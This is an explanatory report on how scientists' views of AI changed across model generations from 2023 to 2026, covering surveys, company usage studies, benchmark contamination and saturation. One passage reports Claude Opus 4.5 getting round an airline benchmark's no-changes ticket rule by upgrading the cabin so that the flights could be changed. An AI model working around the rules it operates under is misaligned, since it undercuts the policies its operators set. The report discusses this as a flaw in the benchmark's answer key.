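# How researchers' assessments of AI in scientific work have changed across model generations

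## What is being judged, and the kinds of evidence

Scientists and mathematicians have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in research since about 2023. At first many called the models unreliable assistants. Later they began comparing them with graduate students, and by late 2026 some compared them with colleagues. The evidence for this change comes from surveys, company records, experiments, tests and the accounts of individual researchers. These sources seldom cover the same model and often measure different things.

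### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model learns to predict what comes next in a document by training on a very large body of text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes training GPT-4 this way, then using human feedback to steer its answers. GPT-4 replied immediately, generating its answer piece by piece. OpenAI warned that it invented facts and made reasoning errors, and advised great care where reliability mattered.

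A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the model was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop approaches that failed. Its accuracy also rose with the time it spent on a problem. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question contest for strong American high-school students, the full o1 model solved 11.1 problems on average, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4o, an ordinary language model from earlier that year.

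An agent is a language model with tools, such as a code runner, files and web search, that works through many steps on its own. The same model can be used as a chatbot or as an agent, so its name alone does not show which one a researcher tried. By late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model could work on an engineering problem for days and direct more than a thousand other agents.

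Most of the assessments concern a handful of releases. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) presented GPT-5 as one model uniting the reasoning and agent abilities of earlier products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 later that year, and eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI* (2025) reported the company's view that it suited complex technical work and in-depth research. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as the public version, with added safeguards, of a model that Anthropic had at first let only a few organisations use. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", but the reporter added that its reliability on advanced work outside the laboratory remained to be seen.

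| Release | Model | Maker | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Language model |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | Reasoning model |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Reasoning model with agent functions |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Reasoning model, often run as an agent |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Reasoning model, run as an agent on tasks lasting days |
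| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Reasoning model, run as an agent inside ordinary software |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Update of Fable 5 |

### Capability, usefulness and welcome

A physicist who calls a model "good" may be making any of three judgements. The first is about capability, or what the model gets right under stated conditions. The second is about usefulness, which depends on the physicist's daily work and how long the output takes to check. The third is about whether the physicist wants the model around at all, given how it may affect students, jobs and credit for discoveries.

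A high test score is evidence only of capability, and only on the kind of problem tested. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and o1 scored higher than they did. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was better at "solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve", which did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects.

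Judgements of how capable, useful and welcome AI is can change in different directions, as the invented case of a virologist, Marta, shows. In 2023 GPT-4 gets her statistics wrong but tidies her English, which saves her an hour a week, and she is glad of it. In 2025 a reasoning model gets the statistics right and saves her most of a day, but she likes it less because her new student has stopped learning to do the analysis himself. By 2026 the models are far more capable, but Marta has moved to a project on a dangerous virus. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2's safeguards pass many biology questions to a less capable model, so she gets less help than the year before. She nevertheless welcomes the model more than she did in 2025, because her student now uses it to test his own understanding.

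If Marta filled in a questionnaire about Fable 5.2, she would partly be rating a different model from the one named on her screen.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In an opinion survey, researchers answer questions about what they use and what they think of it. *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,226 responses from published researchers and kept 816 after checks for completeness and quality. Of these respondents, 81% had used language models somewhere in their research, most often to find information and edit text, and least often to analyse or generate data. Surveys are the most direct evidence of whether researchers welcome the models, and they reach people who would never write an essay on the subject. They cannot establish that the models' answers were correct. They are also open to selection effects, where those who take part differ from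 those who don't. People with strong feelings about AI are probably more likely to complete a questionnaire on it, so the 81% may be too high for published researchers in general.

Survey questions about time saved need separate treatment, because the answers look like measurements. The usual quantity is the speed-up, s, the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI:

s = T(without) / T(with)

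A speed-up of s saves a share 1 − 1/s of the time. Suppose an analysis takes a chemist six hours by hand. With a model, she has a draft after one hour and spends two more checking it. Her speed-up is 6/3 = 2, so she has saved half the time. If she forgets to count the checking, she will report a speed-up of 6 and a saving of 83%. The three hours she saved are 7.5% of a forty-hour week, so doubling her speed on this task far from doubles her total output.

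The weak point in a self-report is T(without). The chemist did the analysis once, with the model, and can only guess how long it would have taken her otherwise. Some published figures don't include even a guess. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, a customer says that tasks which took previous models two hours now take thirty minutes. This is a fourfold speedup over previous models, but it doesn't show how either compares with a person working alone.

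A randomised experiment deals with this directly by assigning AI to people or tasks by chance, so the organisers can measure the average time without it. They can also have independent judges rate the quality of the work. Experiments are less realistic, however, because the tasks must be short enough for many people to finish, which rules out a two-year research project that may come to nothing. They are also slow to organise, and the model being tested gets older in the meantime.

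Usage logs are AI companies' records of what people asked and which tools the model ran. They do not depend on anyone's memory, and they can show that use has grown or moved towards longer tasks. However, they usually do not record whether an answer was right or what the user did with it, so twenty messages on one derivation may reflect progress or wasted time. Each company's logs also cover only its own customers.

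A career-stage comparison likens a model to a person at a particular stage of their career. One theoretical physicist, for example, has rated successive models by the level of graduate student each resembles. Anyone who has supervised a second-year student knows roughly what to expect and how much to check. The comparison also covers judgement and independence, which few tests measure. But it reduces many abilities to a single level, and a model can match that level poorly. OpenAI listed among GPT-4's limitations that it did not learn from experience, whereas a graduate student's ability to do so is most of the reason for taking one on.

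The remaining kind of evidence is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its main weakness is contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. This happens by accident even to careful developers. OpenAI found that portions of BIG-bench, a well-known collection of test tasks, were in GPT-4's training data, and left that benchmark out of its results. The training data also contained a minority of the problems on the human exams, so OpenAI scored each exam with and without those problems and reported the lower score.

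Unpublished problems are the stronger remedy against contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* suggests how much they can matter, with an example from computer security. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen these older flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

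Even a clean test can have an answer key that is too narrow. In one benchmark, a model plays an airline agent whose customer holds a ticket that does not allow changes, and the expected response is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the rules allowed an upgrade to another cabin, after which the flights could be changed. Anthropic reports that the benchmark scored this as a failure. The same problem can occur when a research question has several legitimate solutions. A larger limitation is that someone else has already chosen the test problem and knows it has an answer, whereas in research, finding such a problem is often the hard part.

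### Why generations are hard to compare

Most surveys that run for several years are repeated cross-sections, which put the same questions to different people each time, whereas a panel returns to the same people. The distinction matters because opinion varies by group, so a change in who responds can be mistaken for a change in opinion. Liao and colleagues found that junior researchers and those who are not native speakers of English reported more use and greater benefits, while women and more experienced researchers had greater ethical concerns. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of junior and 30% of senior scientists approved of AI, a survey with equal numbers of each would show 45% approval. If juniors made up 70% of the next survey, approval would rise to 51% even if nobody had changed their mind. Panels avoid this problem, but they lose members over time, and those who leave may be the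 ones who lost interest.

The work being judged also changes, because people give better tools harder jobs. Anthropic's testers told the company that tasks "near-impossible" for its previous model a few weeks earlier were now within reach of Claude Opus 4.5. A mathematician might complain in both 2023 and 2026 that the model is wrong half the time, even though it has improved enormously, because she has moved from textbook exercises to open lemmas.

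Ratings of a model against people also depend on which people it is compared with. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, which OpenAI placed at about the 90th percentile. A reanalysis by Martinez, summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), put the model at the 68th percentile of those who sit the exam in July and the 45th of qualified attorneys. On the written sections, it was at the 15th percentile of attorneys. "Graduate student" is unlikely to be a more stable standard, because departments and supervisors differ, and a graduate student in 2026 may well be using the models in question.

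A benchmark can serve as a fixed measure only until it saturates, which happens when top models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI said in 2024 that this had already happened to two standard mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. GPQA Diamond, the test on which o1 beat the PhDs, has also saturated. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists six models on it, all between 92.6% and 96.0%. A set of unpublished physics problems has saturated as well.

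How much a new generation appears to improve therefore depends heavily on the test. The Next Web (2026) reported that the score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% with Astra. The score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests agents on scientific workflows, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a life-sciences benchmark. A biologist who saw no great change that September and a computational scientist who saw a revolution could both have been describing their own work accurately.

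Finally, published evidence tends to lag behind model releases. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. Among those from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Slow peer review is only part of the reason. Of the journal articles that had usable dates and had been overtaken by a newer model by publication, 80.6% had already been overtaken when the journal received them. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) puts the average delay between a model family's release and the study's publication at about six quarters by mid-2026. The delay would have been nearly eleven quarters if researchers had kept testing the same mix of models as in 2023.

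A delay matters less if the newer model is hardly better, so Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the gap in ability using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates. Among 746 papers with a stated date, the median gap was much smaller, at 3.52 points. They note that a result can be behind the frontier and still be true of the model tested, but they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Only about a fifth of full-text papers on reasoning models disclose whether the reasoning was switched on.

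## Opinion surveys of researchers repeated from 2023 to 2026

Several publishers, journals and polling firms have surveyed researchers about AI more than once since 2023. Most of these surveys show a steep rise in use. Approval and confidence did not rise with it, and on some measures they fell, even though the models improved greatly. None of the surveys is a proper panel, which would question the same people each time, and some questions changed from year to year, so part of the apparent change in opinion may not be real.

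### How many researchers use AI

*Wiley Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications in New Study* describes how the academic publisher Wiley gathered the first results for its ExplanAItions series. In March and April 2024, it surveyed 1,043 researchers about their attitudes and habits. Over the summer it held 18 hour-long interviews to refine a list of possible uses of AI in research, and in August and September it surveyed 4,946 people about that list. Wiley paid for tree planting for each response as a thank-you. In August 2025 it surveyed another 2,430 researchers and published the first results in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025). Neither announcement explains how Wiley chose the people it invited.

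The 84% in that title is the share who used AI tools for any purpose, up from 57% in 2024. The share who used AI for research and publishing tasks rose less, from 45% to 62%. According to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*, the 45% came from the first 1,043 respondents, in spring 2024, so the rise took about sixteen months rather than a year.

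Elsevier found an increase similar to Wiley's. Its *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* reports that 58% of researchers had used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 37% the year before. Cursor's *Elsevier reports* gives the earlier figure as 34% and the 2025 sample as 3,200 people. In the life sciences, BioInformatics Inc.'s *Artificial Intelligence (AI) is Everywhere in Life Science Labs in 2026* (2026) reports that use rose from 75% in 2023 to 87% in April 2025, when the firm surveyed 408 scientists.

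These surveys show the same trend in researchers' use of AI, but their estimates for 2025 ranged from 58% to 87%. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as use. A scientist who once asked a chatbot to shorten an abstract can truthfully give the same answer as one who runs all her analyses through it.

The survey with the most careful recruitment has run only once. In June 2024, two large German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, invited all their employees to answer anonymously. 190 Research Blog's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, which summarises the study by Chugunova and colleagues, reports 6,215 complete responses from researchers and describes them as broadly representative of the two organisations. Inviting everyone prevented the organisers from choosing enthusiasts, but it didn't remove the selection effect. The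 questions covered AI tools in general, so a microscopist's image-recognition software counted as well as ChatGPT.

Liao and colleagues' one-time survey, published the same year, put use in research at 81%, nearly twice Wiley's 45% for the spring of 2024. That gap is larger than the growth recorded in any of the repeated surveys. Because results depend so much on the question asked, a single percentage for "researchers who use AI" means little without it, and the trend within one series is more informative than a comparison between two.

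### Whether researchers approve of it

The journal *Nature* polled scientists in 2023 and again in 2026, publishing the later poll of 1,907 respondents on 9 June 2026. According to BizPac Review's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds* (2026), almost 48% felt negative about AI, 30% felt positive and 22% felt neutral. AI's current effect on scientific research was negative according to 31% of respondents and positive according to 23%. Another question covered the use of tools such as language models to help analyse data and literature, and 63% said the risks outweighed any potential benefits.

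Even so, a quarter of these people used AI for research daily, 26% weekly and 15% monthly, while 34% never did. Almost 60% believed they would fall behind without it. Alexander Gibson, a PhD candidate in Australia who studies clinical prediction models, told *Nature* that anyone who wanted to keep up had to adopt some of the tools.

Many respondents who used AI tools also thought that the risks of these tools outweighed their benefits. Users made up 66% of respondents, and 63% of respondents thought the risks were greater. These shares add up to 129%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 29% of respondents, or more than two in five users, belonged to both groups. The true share is probably higher, because the overlap is as low as 29% only if every non-user thought the risks were greater.

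Comparing this poll with *Nature*'s 2023 survey of about 1,600 researchers does not show that scientists turned against AI in three years. In the earlier sample, 48% developed or studied AI themselves, and such people will think better of it than scientists at large. Another 30% used AI without developing it, and 22% did not use it. DailyAI's *Science journal Nature surveys 1,600 researchers about AI* (2023) describes many respondents as optimistic about AI's benefits but also reports growing concern about its effect on science.

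The share of non-users is an even clearer reason for caution in comparing the two *Nature* polls. It rose from 22% to 34% between them, while falling in the Wiley, Elsevier and BioInformatics Inc. surveys over the same period. Scientists as a whole are unlikely to have been giving up AI. It is more likely that the 2026 poll drew more people who avoid it, or that the two polls defined "use" differently. In either case, the 2026 figures describe that year's respondents, but their difference from the 2023 figures is not a reliable measure of change.

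Answer options can affect survey results as much as samples do. *One in three researchers now using ChatGPT at work* (Times Higher Education, 2024) reported that in Elsevier's survey of more than 2,200 researchers, 1% felt negative about AI, 41% felt positive, 48% had mixed feelings and 10% were unsure. Two years later, 48% of respondents to *Nature*'s survey felt negative. Negative opinion almost certainly didn't rise that much. Elsevier offered "mixed feelings" as an answer, whereas the middle position in *Nature*'s results was "neutral". A researcher who is grateful for help with English but worried about fabricated papers has mixed feelings, not neutral ones, and may well have answered "negative" given *Nature*'s options.

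The longest yearly series comes from SciPinion, a company that runs online polls of scientists. In 2023 it asked whether they were optimistic that AI would improve their own area of expertise or concerned that it would do more harm than good, and 186 people answered. SciPinion's *Scientists' Evolving Views on AI* compares the results with those of 2024:

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Very optimistic | 26.9% | 22.2% |
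| Somewhat optimistic | 41.4% | 47.6% |
| Very concerned | 5.4% | 8.7% |

SciPinion's samples are too small to support its suggestion that opinion might be polarising. In 2023, 5.4% of 186 respondents were "very concerned", which is ten people. In 2024 the share was 8.7%, or about eleven people if the question drew as many answers as the 124 given to a companion question about AI's benefit to society. The combined share of both kinds of optimists went from 68.3% to 69.8%, too small a difference to indicate a change in samples of this size.

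In 2025 SciPinion asked instead whether respondents' optimism or pessimism had changed over time. Of the 43 people whose explanations it printed, 21 had become more favourable and 14 less. In 2026, four commenters were more favourable than the year before and seven were less. People who comment on a poll are not typical even of those who answer it, and a handful of different commenters would have reversed the result.

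The answer options for the main question also changed. In 2023 they were degrees of optimism or concern and "no opinion", and a respondent who called AI a "good servant, bad master" chose "somewhat optimistic". By 2026 they included "mixed", for people who saw both significant benefits and significant risks. SciPinion shows explanations from 16 of the 68 people who answered, and 11 of those 16 had chosen "mixed". The share of optimistic answers could therefore have dropped sharply by 2026 without anyone's opinion changing.

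### Whether they think AI outperforms people

Wiley asked about ability more directly, by presenting researchers with 43 possible uses of AI and asking how well it performed compared with humans. In 2024, Wiley reported that "a majority believe that AI currently outperforms humans in over half" of the uses. In 2025, the share of uses fell to 30%.

News reports treated this as a share of respondents. Climateer Investing's *AI gets more 'meh' as you get to know it better* (2025) reproduces a passage in which The Register, a technology site, wrote that 53% of respondents in 2024 thought AI was already exceeding human capabilities, and that the number had dropped to less than a third. But the percentages are almost certainly shares of the uses in the survey, since 23 of 43 uses is 53% and 13 of 43 is 30%. Most respondents probably favoured AI for 23 of the uses in 2024 and, if the list stayed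 the same, for 13 in 2025.

The difference matters because a count of majorities can change a lot when opinion barely changes. If 52% of researchers thought AI was better for ten of the uses in 2024, 48% thought so in 2025, and nothing else changed, all ten would drop out of the count. The headline figure would fall from 53% to 30%, even though only four researchers in a hundred would have changed their answer on each of those uses. The real shift may have been bigger, but the published percentages don't establish that.

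Other answers suggest a real increase in caution. Concern about inaccuracies and invented facts rose from 51% to 64%, and concern about privacy and security rose from 47% to 58%. Briefly's *AI gets more 'meh' the more you use it, researchers find* (2025) says that agreement rose on every question about obstacles to AI. Wiley's published figures don't quite support that, because the share of researchers who named a lack of guidelines or training as an obstacle fell from 63% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, though the wording may have differed.

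Researchers nonetheless found the tools useful. In the 2025 survey, 85% said that AI had improved their efficiency, and close to three-quarters said it had improved both the quantity and the quality of their work. These figures are self-reported and probably come only from respondents who use AI. They are consistent with the lower rating of ability, because a tool that summarises papers less well than a biologist can still save her time if she can check and correct its summary faster than she could write one.

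### Why use rose while approval and confidence did not

Wiley's respondents lost some confidence in what AI can do, while *Nature*'s respondents disliked it and doubted that it was good for science. These complaints may well have different causes.

Wiley's own explanation is that researchers expected too much of AI until they tried it. Some certainly did, such as a SciPinion respondent in 2025 who had thought AI could write regulatory dossiers until learning that it invents facts. Futurism (2025) linked Wiley's results to earlier research in which people trusted AI less the more they learned about how it works.

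Wiley's figures lean against experience as the main cause of researchers' lower confidence in AI, because the seemingly more experienced groups were less sceptical. The Register reported that early adopters thought AI outperformed humans in 59% of uses in 2025, about twice the average. Researchers in companies, who more often get AI tools from their employer, put it at 50%. However, in 2024 Wiley's "early adopters" were the 34% of researchers who said they wanted to be early adopters, so the label may reflect enthusiasm more than years of practice. Company researchers also differ from academics in their tasks as well as their tools. Without a 2024 figure for the same groups, nobody can tell whether experience lowered their confidence from an even higher starting point.

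The comments from SciPinion's respondents don't much support this explanation either. Several people who grew more optimistic in 2025 gave hands-on use as the reason. One was now using AI for protein modelling and for analysing the genetic material of whole microbial communities, and wrote that seeing it work had removed their initial scepticism. In *AI in Scientific Practice* (2026), SciPinion asked respondents for the first time whether their views came mainly from experience with the tools or from the wider discussion about AI.

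Another possible explanation is that the mix of users changed. If nobody in Wiley's survey population stopped using AI between 2024 and 2025, about a third of the 2025 users were new. People who resisted AI for two years before adopting it are likely to be less impressed than those who adopted it immediately, so they would lower average satisfaction even if every early user stayed as satisfied as before.

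Sceptical new adopters can lower the average only on questions put to users. Wiley seems to have asked researchers in general whether AI outperforms humans, so a sceptic who starts using AI was already part of the surveyed population, and she can't lower the average unless her opinion also changes. New adopters could therefore explain why satisfaction among users stays flat in some future survey, but they don't explain Wiley's fall well. A different mix of respondents in the two years is a better explanation. The 2025 sample was half the size of the one that rated the uses in 2024, and Wiley has not published enough about either sample to rule this out.

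Concern about harm explains the *Nature* results much better. A scientist can think AI is very capable and still dislike its effects on journals, students and jobs. The reasons SciPinion's respondents gave in 2025 support this. Of the 14 who had become less favourable, only about three complained mainly that the tools did not work: one had seen more mathematical failures, one had learned about invented facts, and one saw no obvious improvement. The others wrote about students who no longer read, layoffs, fake conferences, wasted electricity and the decline of independent thinking. In 2026 one respondent wrote that "AI is bad for science but good for scientists", while another's pessimism was mostly about American politics and cuts to science.

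SciPinion prints an account number next to each comment, so readers can follow a few people from poll to poll. One of them hoped in 2023 that AI would improve predictions of rare events such as suicide. By 2025 this person had grown more pessimistic because too many college students were using AI to take shortcuts. In a separate SciPinion poll about tools, the same person said Claude was apparently the best or most reliable assistant and reported using AI mainly for statistical code.

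Worries of this kind are common in other fields too. The American Institute of Physics surveyed over 2,000 members of its societies in the summer of 2026, and McKenzie (2026) reported that AI was among their leading worries for the future, behind research funding. Early-career mathematicians surveyed that autumn were anxious about their careers. But worries about harm cannot explain all of the survey results. Researchers doubted AI's ability before the latest models appeared. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* lists as common criticisms that the output is too poor for specialised research and that AI endangers research ethics. Wiley's question about outperforming humans was designed to measure views of ability.

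Competition explains why people who disapprove of AI use it anyway. If a rival group writes grant applications in half the time, a scientist who abstains on principle loses grants without changing what others do. Each researcher may then use AI while wishing that nobody did. Almost 60% of *Nature*'s respondents feared falling behind, which fits this explanation. Among Elsevier's respondents, 68% said the pressure to publish had increased in the past two to three years, and only 33% expected more funding in their field soon. Rising use under these conditions is weak evidence of approval. BioInformatics Inc. found that 87% of the life scientists it surveyed used AI, although half had at least one negative association with it.

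Many respondents may also have judged AI by its weaker versions. In Wiley's 2025 survey, 70% used a free tool, including some of the 48% who had access to a paid one. While 80% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, only 25% used AI research assistants, and on average just 11% of researchers knew of a given specialised tool. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, and PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports that more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which can write and run an analysis by themselves.

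The owner of a second SciPinion account had become more pessimistic by 2025 because there had been "no obvious improvements". In the poll about tools, the same person reported using AI only to the extent that Google searches imposed it. Such limited use can affect a person's opinion of AI, because a summary at the top of a search page is a poor guide to what a reasoning model can do with a dataset.

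Researchers' use of weaker, free chatbots could explain their low confidence in AI, but it is a less convincing explanation for the drop in confidence, because free chatbots improved between 2024 and 2025 and researchers who kept using them should have noticed some improvement. Confidence could still have dropped if researchers took on harder tasks as the models improved, or if they compared their free chatbot with the advances they were reading about. A survey would need to compare free and paid users doing similar work to test this, and Wiley's announcement does not include that comparison.

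Another cause is that the word "AI" in the question came to mean something different to respondents after 2023. When SciPinion asked its users about AI that year, they wrote about self-driving laboratories, robots, medical imaging and the search for new drugs, as well as chatbots. By 2025 and 2026, many comments were about invented references and students' essays. One respondent in the semiconductor industry praised AI tools for chip design but called generative AI useless. Someone with those views could go from optimist to pessimist simply because "AI" had come to suggest ChatGPT.

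Concern about harm, together with competitive pressure, is the best supported of these explanations for the *Nature* poll. The evidence is weaker for the fall in confidence that Wiley found. A more critical sample, a measure that magnifies small changes and some real disappointment may all have contributed.

### Which models they were judging

None of the surveys recorded which model version respondents had used. At most, they recorded the type of tool or its brand. Several were out of date soon after they closed, and the last column of the table gives the first main release after each survey.

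| Survey | Researchers | What it recorded about tools | Next main release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, 2023 | About 1,600 | Whether people developed AI, used it or did neither | o1-preview |
| Wiley, March–April 2024 | 1,043 | Tools by name, chiefly ChatGPT | o1-preview |
| Max Planck and Fraunhofer, June 2024 | 6,215 | AI tools in general | o1-preview |
| Wiley, August 2025 | 2,430 | General or specialised, free or paid | Claude Opus 4.5 |
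| SciPinion, early 2026 | 68 | Nothing in the main opinion question | Claude Fable 5 |
| *Nature*, June 2026 | 1,907 | How often people used AI | Claude Fable 5 |

The survey dates limit which models respondents could have judged. Wiley's respondents in the spring of 2024 could not have tried a reasoning model from OpenAI, because o1-preview was not released until September. GPT-5 came out in the same month as Wiley's second survey, so most of those answers must be based on older models. *Nature* published its 2026 poll on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The 63% who thought the risks outweighed the benefits had no experience with that model or GPT-6 Astra, so their answers are not evidence against either model. Google and OpenAI surveyed scientists later, in the autumn of 2026.

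The brand name of an assistant only partly identifies the model a respondent used. SciPinion's poll about tools, which had 229 answers, let respondents select ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. But "ChatGPT" covered GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, and in either year a subscriber could be using a much stronger model than someone on the free service. One respondent had tried several assistants and found no difference between them. Another thought Claude Code, a programming agent, was the most suitable option for designing analyses in ecology. The two were probably describing AI assistants of different ability.

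If a survey doesn't record which model version researchers used, analysts can't separate a change in the researchers' standards from a change in their tools. Analysts could tell the two apart by asking the same researchers each year which model they used, whether they paid for it and what they last used it for.

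## Three company studies of scientists' AI use in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study that combined the company's usage records with a survey of scientists. Google's respondents reported saving almost a working day each week, and nearly all of OpenAI's respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Many also said that checking the models' output took up part of the time they saved. None of the companies measured how much research anyone completed. Each study covers a single period, so none can show directly how opinions changed between model generations.

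| | Google, Google DeepMind and MIT | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Usage records | About 15 million Gemini interactions | 580,186 messages from 1,819 scientists | 207,049 research sessions |
| People surveyed | 637 | 251 | 528 |
| Who they were | Members of online survey panels in the US and UK | Participants in a free-access programme | Mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences |
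| Main figure on speed | Nearly 7 hours saved a week | Speed-up of about 1.9 | Modelled scenarios only |

### What each company counted

Google studied scientists' AI use with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) starts with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's language model. An automatic classifier removed interactions that were unrelated to work or were part of someone's education. A filter then kept only those from the occupations that do most research, and a second classifier picked out the scientific work among them.

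The figures on time, checking and untested hypotheses come from a separate survey of 637 scientists. Hall (2026) notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that Google recruited them through online panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, and that frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The Google team also catalogued more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Respondents used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, so "AI" in this study covers more than chatbots.

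OpenAI studied people in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a programme that gives scientists free access to its best models. Applicants must belong to a selected research institution and describe their intended scientific use, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from 1,819 participants in seven fields, including biology, physics and mathematics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) says the messages were sent between 20 August and 22 September. OpenAI also surveyed 251 participants, about 14% of the number whose messages it analysed.

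The programme started with the GPT-5.6 family of models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, in the middle of the study period. If participants got the new model immediately, the averages combine results from two model generations.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers research sessions from August and September on the company's personal plans. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) divides these into 128,914 sessions on Claude's general interfaces and 78,135 on Claude Code. A language model assigned each session to a field and a task. 박 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary of the study. The tasks came from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks that its creators also built with a language model. Anthropic's team kept only the labels, not the content of the sessions.

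The companies' percentages are hard to compare because the units differ. A biologist who spends an afternoon with a model on one dataset might add forty messages to OpenAI's total but only one session to Anthropic's. OpenAI also averaged its percentages across scientists, which limits the influence of a few heavy users, whereas Anthropic reported percentages of all sessions.

### What scientists use the models for

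Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's scientific messages in OpenAI's data, and writing and communication made up 26.9%. Requests for the model to carry out a piece of research from start to finish made up 0.4%. That figure may be too high, since the classifier could produce it by mislabeling one message in 250. Most of what scientists give a model is an assistant's work, such as explaining a paper or revising a paragraph, though some may now think of it as a colleague.

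Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, said that most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but that few authors do. He is quoted in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s report on the study. More than a quarter of the scientists in the study had also used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid.

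Anthropic compared the share of sessions on each kind of task with the share of research time scientists spend on it, excluding teaching, reviewing and other non-research work.

| Task | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
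| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Writing makes up twice as large a share of Claude sessions as it does of research time, and data gathering makes up less than half as large a share. The Claude Code column partly reflects use by AI and machine learning researchers, who are 1.2% of the world's researchers but account for 15.2% of Claude Code sessions.

Anthropic attributes the differences to scientists using Claude for tasks it is capable of doing. A language model rated how well AI could in theory perform each task. Tasks in the top fifth of these ratings appeared about twice as often on Claude, and four times as often on Claude Code, as expected from the time researchers spend on them. Tasks in the bottom fifth, which include most physical work, hardly appeared. A task's importance was a worse predictor of use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research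 Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), the 528 scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked ideas and hypotheses as most important to research results and data gathering second, but neither accounts for much of their Claude use.

This pattern is weaker evidence about capability than it seems, because the ratings were generated by a language model rather than measured by tests. A model that rated every task involving text or code as easy for AI would produce much the same pattern, since people mostly bring text and code to a chatbot because those are what it can take. A better test would be whether scientists use AI more for a task after a new model improves at it, but two months of data are not enough to show that.

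Anthropic suggested several reasons for its low figure for ideas. Scientists may develop ideas during sessions that the classifier labelled as something else, some prefer to do their own thinking, and others find current models limited at it. OpenAI's corresponding figure is far higher, at 68%, but it counts every scientist who sent at least three messages exploring or refining research ideas in about five weeks. A chemist who sent three messages about a hypothesis and three hundred about code would count towards the 68%, even though only 1% of her messages were about ideas.

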